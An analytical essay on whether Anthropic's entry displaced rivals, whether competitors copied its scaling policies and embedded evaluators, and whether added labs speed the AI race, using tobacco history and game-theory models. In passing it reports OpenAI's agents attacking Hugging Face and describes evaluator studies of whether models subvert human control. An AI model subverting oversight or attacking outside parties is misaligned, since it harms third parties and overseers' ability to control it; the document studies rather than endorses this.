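Anthropic said in April 2026 that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025, and in March 2026 the company said it was taking in about $2 billion a month. OpenAI kept growing while Anthropic more than tripled, so most of Anthropic's new revenue can't have been money that customers were already paying OpenAI. Anthropic could still have displaced OpenAI's sales, because OpenAI might have grown much faster without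 it. The two companies also count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes Anthropic's figure look larger by comparison.

Anthropic's growing market share does not by itself show that customers left OpenAI for Anthropic, because the whole market was growing quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The firm also estimated that this spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, by the middle of 2025. When spending more than doubles, a company can lose half its share and still sell more than before. Only 11% of the teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed supplier in the past year.

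Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp, which provides company payment cards and can see what its customers buy, found in early 2026 that about a quarter of its customers paid Anthropic and about a third paid OpenAI. Roughly four in five of those paying Anthropic also paid OpenAI. This resembles dual use in tobacco, but a subscription doesn't show how much a company uses each product. A company might keep a few ChatGPT accounts but use Claude for nearly all its programming.

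Some customers clearly treat ChatGPT and Claude as substitutes. When the Pentagon and Anthropic got into a dispute in February 2026, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. Some ChatGPT users objected, and the research firm Sensor Tower found that the number of Americans deleting the app in a day roughly quadrupled. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. But a few days of app downloads can't show where billions of dollars in business revenue came from.

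Computing power is harder to classify as a replacement or an addition. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.6 the year before. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, and its deals have since reached $500 billion. Factories can't quickly make more advanced chips, so in the short run a chip Anthropic rents may be one a rival can't get. Over several years, large orders lead chipmakers and power companies to build more, so the same contract could mostly displace rivals' computing power in its first year and mostly add to the total by its fifth.

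Investors haven't had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, either. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all backed both. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI announced a $122 billion round the next month. Anthropic plainly didn't prevent OpenAI from raising money, but that doesn't prove it brought new money into the industry. Enthusiasm for AI could have raised both companies' funding, much as a taste for risk can lead the same teenager to vape and to smoke.

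Outages could provide better evidence. When Claude is down for a few hours, its customers' requests either go to another lab or wait until it returns, and the resellers that route requests between models record which happens. If most requests go elsewhere, rivals would otherwise do much of Claude's everyday work. These records could not show whether a customer took up AI because of Claude, or how many data centres investors would have paid for without Anthropic.

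## Whether rivals copy the safety or undercut it

If a careful company with a small market share does any good, it does most of it by influencing its rivals. American cigarette makers provide an early test, because for about three years in the late 1950s they competed openly on how little tar their brands gave off.

### The tar derby

Before that competition began, smoking in the United States had fallen for two years running, from 3,886 cigarettes per adult in 1952 to 3,546 in 1954, a drop of about 9%. Reader's Digest had published an article on cigarettes and lung cancer in December 1952, and a year later Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice caused tumours.

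Cigarette companies in those years often used health claims in their advertisements. Lorillard sold Kent as protection, and Philip Morris said its namesake brand took "the fear out of smoking". In 1955 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates American advertising, issued guidelines against health claims and against low-tar claims without good scientific proof. Advertisers then went back to promoting taste.

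Filtered cigarettes then got worse. A congressional subcommittee under John Blatnik concluded after hearings in 1957 that many filtered brands delivered about as much tar and nicotine as unfiltered ones, because companies had loosened the filters and used stronger tobacco. A company that did this improved the taste without losing customers, since smokers had no tar and nicotine figures to compare.

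In the summer of 1957 Reader's Digest printed laboratory measurements of tar and nicotine for the leading brands and praised Kent, whose sales shot up. Other companies cut their tar and advertised the numbers, in a contest people called the tar derby. By 1960 the machine-measured tar and nicotine in an average cigarette had fallen by roughly 40%. The tar derby ended in early 1960, when the FTC persuaded the companies to leave tar and nicotine figures out of their advertisements. The commission allowed them again in 1966.

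John Calfee, an economist who had worked at the FTC, argued in the magazine *Regulation* in 1986 that the commission had helped the cigarette industry by stopping companies from advertising their cigarettes as less harmful. Such a claim may win customers from rivals, but it also reminds every smoker that cigarettes are harmful, so all the companies lose sales when they all make it. They would be better off if they all stopped, but no company wants to stop first. On Calfee's account, the FTC solved this problem for them, but also removed their main commercial reason to reduce tar.

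The usual reply is that advertisements for filtered and low-tar cigarettes kept people smoking. Richard Pollay and Timothy Dewhirst reviewed company documents and concluded in 2002 that the industry had designed these advertisements to reassure worried smokers and give them an alternative to quitting. A smoker frightened by news that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice could buy Kent, a filtered brand, and feel that the problem was dealt with.

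Sales figures support the reply for the tar derby itself. Cigarette consumption per adult rose 11% between 1957 and 1960, about 3.6% a year, while the companies were advertising tar numbers. It rose only 1.4% a year over the next three years, after they stopped. If such claims frightened people away from cigarettes, consumption should have grown more slowly during the advertising than after it. Calfee's argument fits 1953 and 1954 better, when the advertisements were more alarming, but the cancer news came out at the same time and could explain the whole drop in consumption.

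The part of Calfee's argument about product design holds up better. Rivals loosened or tightened their filters depending on whether anyone was publishing tar figures. But they were competing on tar as measured by a machine, and smokers compensated by puffing harder. If smokers made up for three quarters of the 40% cut in measured tar, each cigarette did only about 10% less harm, and an 11% rise in smoking would have cancelled that benefit. The three quarters is an assumption, and much of the rise in smoking probably had other causes. The example still shows how rivals can copy a safety feature without making anyone much safer.

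### The cigarette Liggett didn't sell

Liggett & Myers, which made Chesterfield and L&M, commissioned its own mouse-skin tests in the 1950s and got the same result as Wynder. Its share of the American market fell from about a fifth after the Second World War to a few per cent by the end of the 1970s, so it had more reason than most companies to try something new.

A Liggett chemist named James Mold worked for years on a project called XA. His team added a palladium catalyst and a nitrate salt to the tobacco so that fewer cancer-causing compounds survived in the smoke. Tar from these cigarettes produced far fewer tumours on mice. By the end of the 1970s Liggett had a patent and a cigarette it could have sold, but never put the cigarette on the market.

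Mold explained why in 1988, testifying in a lawsuit brought by the family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. He said Liggett's lawyers had worried that a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that the company's other cigarettes were dangerous. Lawyers attended the project's meetings and collected the notes afterwards. Mold also testified that Liggett's management had told him that someone at Philip Morris had threatened to "clobber" the company if it went ahead.

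The evidence for the threat is second-hand, and the jury in that case did not find that the companies had conspired, but the threat is plausible. In the 2006 racketeering case, Judge Kessler found that the big companies had long had a "gentleman's agreement" not to test smoke on animals in their own laboratories. A company that used mouse tests to sell a cigarette would have embarrassed all the others. But fear of lawsuits could have stopped XA even without pressure from rivals, and Liggett's side said that tests on mouse skin did not prove the cigarette was safer for people.

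Liggett's parent company eventually sold a palladium cigarette, Omni, in 2001, but few smokers bought it. XA might have done better in 1979, when Liggett could have been the only company with such a product, but Omni's failure suggests that Philip Morris had little to fear from XA's sales. The danger to Philip Morris was in court, where lawyers could have asked why it didn't sell a safer cigarette too.

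### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett did damage its rivals in court twenty years later. By 1996 it had about 2% of the market and could not afford to keep fighting lawsuits. Its owner, the financier Bennett LeBow, also wanted to take control of RJR Nabisco, a much larger cigarette maker, and hoped that a way out of the litigation would appeal to RJR's shareholders. In March 1996 Liggett settled a large class action and the claims of five states, the first time a cigarette company had settled such a case.

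A year later it settled with 22 states. This time it said publicly that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and that the industry had aimed its marketing at minors. It also agreed to hand over documents, including some about joint meetings with its rivals' lawyers. The other companies went to court to keep the documents about those meetings secret.

None of the rivals copied the admission at the time. Philip Morris waited until October 1999 to acknowledge on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and is addictive. But they did start negotiating, and in June 1997 they agreed to a $368.5 billion deal, which Congress failed to pass. In November 1998 they settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years.

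Liggett wasn't solely responsible for that. A paralegal had leaked thousands of Brown & Williamson documents in 1994, Minnesota was forcing the release of others through its own lawsuit, and dozens of states were suing. Liggett probably sped up the outcome. It was also well rewarded, because under the 1998 settlement it owes nothing unless its market share exceeds about 1.65%, so it can sell cigarettes for less than its rivals can.

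Liggett was only loosely a safety-branded competitor, and its motives were mostly financial, but it changed the industry more in two years than XA had in twenty. Philip Morris would have found it much harder to do the same. Liggett, with 2% of the market, could survive giving up part of its profits, while an admission by Philip Morris would have exposed a company with half the industry's sales to lawsuits.

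### From one scaling policy to a dozen

The best-known candidate for a copied safety practice in AI is the responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. For each level, Anthropic listed the safeguards it would need before it trained or released such a model. Anthropic said it would pause if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to put those safeguards in place.

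OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both used the same basic design, in which a company tests for dangerous capabilities and must have certain safeguards in place if it finds one. Amodei and Anthropic have often cited this as an example of the race to the top.

*Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's strategy, suggests another explanation, that the three companies may have been reacting to the same regulatory pressure. Their documents would then look alike even if nobody had copied anybody. The dates and wording help to distinguish copying from a shared reaction to regulation.

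The case for imitation is strongest for OpenAI, whose framework followed Anthropic's quickly though no law required it. But the British government had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI said that October that it was working on one. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, had also been developing this kind of policy with several labs and published its own explanation a week after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI and Google also used different terms from Anthropic's. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical, and Google wrote of Critical Capability Levels. This suggests that each company drafted its own version of an idea that was circulating, and that Anthropic's example made it harder for the others to do nothing.

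For most other companies, outside pressure is the better explanation. Four days after Google published its framework, 16 companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in roughly the first ten days of that month, which suggests they were mostly responding to the deadline. Anthropic may still have shaped what they were asked to sign, since governments could point to its policy as a working example. By December 2025 about a dozen companies had such policies, and METR had published several editions of a comparison of their common elements.

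The companies' actions once their models became dangerous enough for the rules to apply are a better test than the documents. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology under its own framework and added comparable safeguards. That same month xAI released Grok 4, which was about as capable, without publishing a safety report, and staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. The labs that already took the risk seriously acted alike, but one that didn't take it seriously failed to follow them. That failure matters more than the other labs' agreement when any one lab could cause a disaster.

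Some of the copying also weakened safety commitments. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI put a similar clause in its framework in April 2025. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied the third level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude the most sophisticated insiders.

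California adopted part of this model in SB 53, the AI safety law that Anthropic supported. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. But the law doesn't require anyone to stop training a model, and it lets each company choose its own thresholds, so even a lenient scaling policy can comply.

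### Version 3

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its own policy in February 2026, dropping the promise to pause alone. Zarkesh cites an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, for this change.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish detailed risk reports every few months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It also said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

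Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests were less conclusive than it had hoped and could leave unclear whether a model was safe or dangerous. Some of the security measures planned for the highest levels, such as protection against the best state hackers, were probably beyond any company without government help. Anthropic had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to act, but the mood in Washington had turned against regulation. It saw little benefit to the world in stopping alone while its rivals kept building.

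The first two reasons are about whether the promise was practical. The others amount to a fairly open admission by Anthropic that the race to the top had not worked well enough. Rivals had copied the format of Anthropic's policy, but not the willingness to stop that was supposed to make it effective.

The condition that replaced the old promise may rarely be met. Suppose three labs are within a month or two of each other, and each promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead. None is clearly ahead, so none delays, even if all three agree that the danger is serious. A lab that did pull ahead could still avoid delaying by saying that the race was close. A promise to stop if the others also stop would work better, provided each lab could check that the others had.

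### Evaluators

Amodei made that kind of checking the first step of the plan he published on 12 September 2026. Evaluators embedded in each lab would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators at Anthropic were to have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control.

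Altman promised the same for OpenAI later that day, using Anthropic's standard of "employee-like access". This is the clearest case on record of a rival responding directly to Anthropic's example. But Anthropic was itself responding partly to OpenAI. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of two reasons for the plan. Both companies also had reasons to look responsible that week, as Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days earlier and politicians in Washington were talking about urgent regulation.

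Both labs also had earlier experience with outside assessment, having joined METR's pilot early in the year and given it access to their models' raw reasoning. METR's use of the same method at different labs may explain some of the apparent copying between them.

What each company has delivered so far differs:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Assessors | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
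| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Access | "Employee-like" for a METR team | Set separately for each assessment |
| Can the company redact confidential material? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's attack. Anthropic's reason for using evaluators is that it can't publish safety information that would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

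OpenAI's version is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

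The four groups will still examine important questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will be closer to a contractor than an inspector because it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

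Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists but says that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's 12 September statement. OpenAI publicly matched Anthropic's promise within a day, but the programme it built two months later is closer to the accord's looser standard.

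Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed that it has not fully met its own standard either. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar on redactions, and in one respect more explicit. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit the company, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The comparison with banks is misleading for the same reason, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. This is a good argument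 against treating evaluators as regulators, but a weaker one against having them, because METR's reviews have already made public several things that were awkward for Anthropic. But if every lab copies this arrangement, all of them will be able to dismiss their own evaluators.

### OpenAI's losses

On 22 November, ten weeks after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist published perplexity losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a step Anthropic had not taken. Zarkesh called the losses an olive branch. Pachocki wrote that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures mattered more, and linked the word "shared" to Amodei's essay.

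The measure comes from pretraining. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

A lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69 using natural logarithms.

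OpenAI gave this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until the field had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring models by reading their chain of thought. At the recent pace, a company's models would pass through a band 0.02 wide in about seven weeks, compared with most of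 a year at the earlier pace.

Such a limit would be a common rule, so it would avoid the weakness of Anthropic's old pledge, but which company it would hurt depends on the details. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Say two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one lab divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other divides it into 130, its loss per token is 0.54, and it appears to have crossed the limit long ago. Counting loss per character would fix this, and several OpenAI employees quickly said that the proposal was not specific and that such an adjustment would be easy. Davidmanheim objects that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

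A more serious problem is that labs can improve a model after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but had about the same perplexity score. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training, so a cap on perplexity would not have limited it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among downloadable models, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models did overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading labs, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it is, particularly since labs under a cap would put all their effort into methods it didn't cover. Zach Stein-Perlman,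 commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather limit computing power, and adds that a lab could deliberately make its perplexity look worse while losing little of the abilities it cares about. Cigarette makers had the opposite incentive, to make tar levels look lower, and they did so by putting holes in their filters.

OpenAI disadvantaged itself by making the disclosure and asked for nothing in advance, whatever the disclosure's faults as a limit. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why perplexity is a poor measure. He reports that Anthropic prefers to test what models can do but had not named a specific alternative. Calvin suspects that equivalent figures for Anthropic's models are in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted, though he has no inside information.

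Anthropic responded with a different kind of restraint. By the end of November, it had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei had also proposed a law setting speed limits on AI that builds better AI. Anthropic had not published its losses. OpenAI had welcomed the call for guardrails but had not given its assessors the access that Altman promised in September.

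## Whether one more competitor makes the race faster

Even if every rival copied Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic could still do harm by making the others hurry. Racing pressure, the incentive to move fast that competitors give one another, is hard to observe because labs rarely explain the timing of their releases. Researchers have therefore studied it mostly with mathematical models, in which they can add a competitor and work out what changes.

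### Winning by cutting corners

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which predates Anthropic. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

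A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and success is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival succeeds instead, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing to that rival. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but the smaller µ is, the more easily a team can win by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

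s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it gives up less by making its own AI more dangerous.

Enmity between teams (e) can affect the risk more than the number of teams does. With three teams, halving e cuts the risk from 67% to 33%, while removing one team cuts it only to 50%. In these terms, Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic distrusts its rivals is a complaint about e. A third team could make the race safer if it made all the teams trust each other more.

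An extra team can also reduce the risk if each team knows its own skill but not the others'. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the formula gives a risk of about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. But if skill matters less, with µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

### Gan's three labs

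In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race between today's labs. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between serving customers and developing more capable AI. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months of living with AI models that are already dangerous.

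A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay would cut the total hazard if every lab took it. A racing lab accepts the month only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

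- N is the number of labs, which Gan sets at 3.
- r is the discount rate, the cost of waiting a month for future profits, at 0.25%.
- κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π ÷ (Π + N·B). Gan sets it at 0.5.

A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard but bears the whole loss from waiting, so the discount rate counts three times: 0.25% for the waiting and 0.5% for the hazard the lab can ignore. The contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, which brings the total to about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slowed all three labs together, one of them would still win the prize, so they would accept any month of delay that cut the hazard by at least 0.25%.

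These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, not the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 75%, cutting the hazard by 8.3% lowers the probability to about 73%. So racing labs would turn down a one-month delay that reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 74%.

Gan's main results are:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
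|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the common rule, the labs almost stop, and they finish only because their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Governments or companies are more likely to accept a delay of at most a year than a near stop. That delay lowers the risk to 47%, a little below the risk in a two-lab race.

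One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs as well, but only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from applying the same limit to everyone. If the first lab instead cuts its research to 10%, the other two go down to 46%, and the risk is still 68%.

In Gan's model, adding a third lab to a two-lab race raises the risk from 53% to 75%. If all three labs then raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls back to 53.6%. Gan does not compare these results, but together they imply that the newcomer has to bring about a fivefold increase in all three labs' safety share to offset almost all of the risk its entry added. The increase has to be this large partly because labs respond to better safety by racing harder, raising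 research from 50% to 75% of their computing power.

A careful lab could also make safety research more productive for everyone, for example by publishing its methods. If all the labs learned 1.5 times as much from each month of safety work, the risk would be 59%, and if they learned twice as much, it would be 44%. To offset the risk added by its entry, the third lab would therefore have to increase this learning by a factor somewhere between 1.5 and 2. That is a large increase, but it is easier to imagine than Anthropic persuading OpenAI to spend five times as much on safety.

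### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows what follows if real labs race this hard, but not whether they do.

The results also depend a good deal on the inputs. If the market rewards a head start half as much, the risk with three labs is 49%, lower than with two labs under the original assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The hurdle for a month of delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%.

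In Gan's model, the labs are identical and their safety spending stays fixed throughout the race. This leaves out most of the case for Anthropic, which is that it behaves differently from the other labs and changes what they do. On the other hand, the model keeps the industry's total hazard the same at any given research speed, however many labs there are, even though each new lab is another place where an accident can start. When Gan allows for this, a lab may race less hard as others join, but total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five in the cases calculated.

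In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of a common rule. This result requires every lab to publish immediately and completely, so Anthropic's early policy of keeping such findings private may still have been right. A lab that publishes alone helps its rivals improve, including some abroad.

Safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, leave the hurdle where it was.

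### Would rivals slow down too?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous. Gan assumes that a new lab brings its own computing power, whereas they assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which more firms divide into smaller shares. Total speed still rises because each firm shifts more of its share from safety to speed. So even if Anthropic had only taken chips and money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, its entry could have made the industry faster.

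Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win. This is close to Amodei's argument that powerful AI is coming anyway. Firms can all end up worse off by acting on this reasoning, even if it is correct for each of them individually.

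They are more hopeful than Gan about one firm's restraint. If a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less to fear from falling behind. Gan finds that when the labs are roughly level, rivals respond to one lab's small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times B, where N is the number of labs and B is the business each lab keeps anyway. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. With three labs the threshold is three times B, which is the value Gan uses, so rivals neither slow down nor speed up in response to a small slowdown. With four labs the threshold rises to eight times B.

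Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also consider a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, which resembles a safety-branded competitor. Such a project could make private firms more cautious and reduce overall risk in some circumstances. But it doesn't have to win the race, while Anthropic's leaders think their company has to stay at the front to have influence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. The firms race when the danger is low but hold back when it is high because a disaster would end their profits too. When the danger is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

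When the firms do hold back, the one behind keeps racing until it catches up. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either the research or its rival catches up. This strategy resembles Anthropic's 2026 promise to delay if it is leading and the risk is significant. The model also suggests that a careful company might matter most in the middle range, where a visible pause by the leader could persuade its rival that both will hold back. However, it has only two firms, so it doesn't show what a third would do.

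Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that can hide a new model can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find almost the opposite. In their simplest example, with two teams and both µ and e at 1, making both teams' skill public raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts corners when it sees that its rival is close.

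The main difference is that Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other as they go. Real labs respond to each other constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is a better guide to disclosures such as OpenAI's perplexity figures. But a lab that learned from those figures that it was only slightly behind might still be tempted to cut corners if it didn't expect anyone to hold back.

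### A race between volunteers

Few researchers have tested any of this on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 2,888 choices by 338 online volunteers, who played in 172 pairs. Each volunteer ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, the safe option moved the company forward one step, and the unsafe option moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately.

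A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a 100-point prize, but it could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this depended on how often it had chosen the unsafe option, and the maximum was 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups.

The researchers' preregistered main predictions failed. Volunteers facing a maximum risk of 90% behaved no more safely than those facing 60%, and people's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The strongest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that people tended to choose the unsafe option when their rival had just done so. The odds of an unsafe choice were then 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model (log-odds of 0.61 to 0.86). A different analysis, planned in advance and allowing for differences between pairs, gave a log-odds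 estimate of only 0.28, which just missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player fell behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant (log-odds of −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048). Leaving out each player's first choice reduced the effect to −0.238, which was no longer significant.

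The experiment gives some reason to think that recklessness, and perhaps caution, spreads between competitors. But it always had two players, so it can't show what happens when a third joins. The volunteers also risked only their own winnings, while a reckless AI lab puts other people at risk.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the game with three to five players, using AI models instead of people. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies behave.

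### What rivals did

Anthropic was still holding back the first Claude when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which is its best evidence that it did not start the race. After ChatGPT's enormous success, Google declared an internal "code red" and announced its own chatbot in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude that March, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public race would probably have begun a few months earlier.

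But Claude may have hurried OpenAI even before Anthropic released it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and told their staff to launch one within weeks. On this account, Anthropic sped up the launch of ChatGPT despite trying not to. It probably sped OpenAI up by months at most, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and was preparing to release it.

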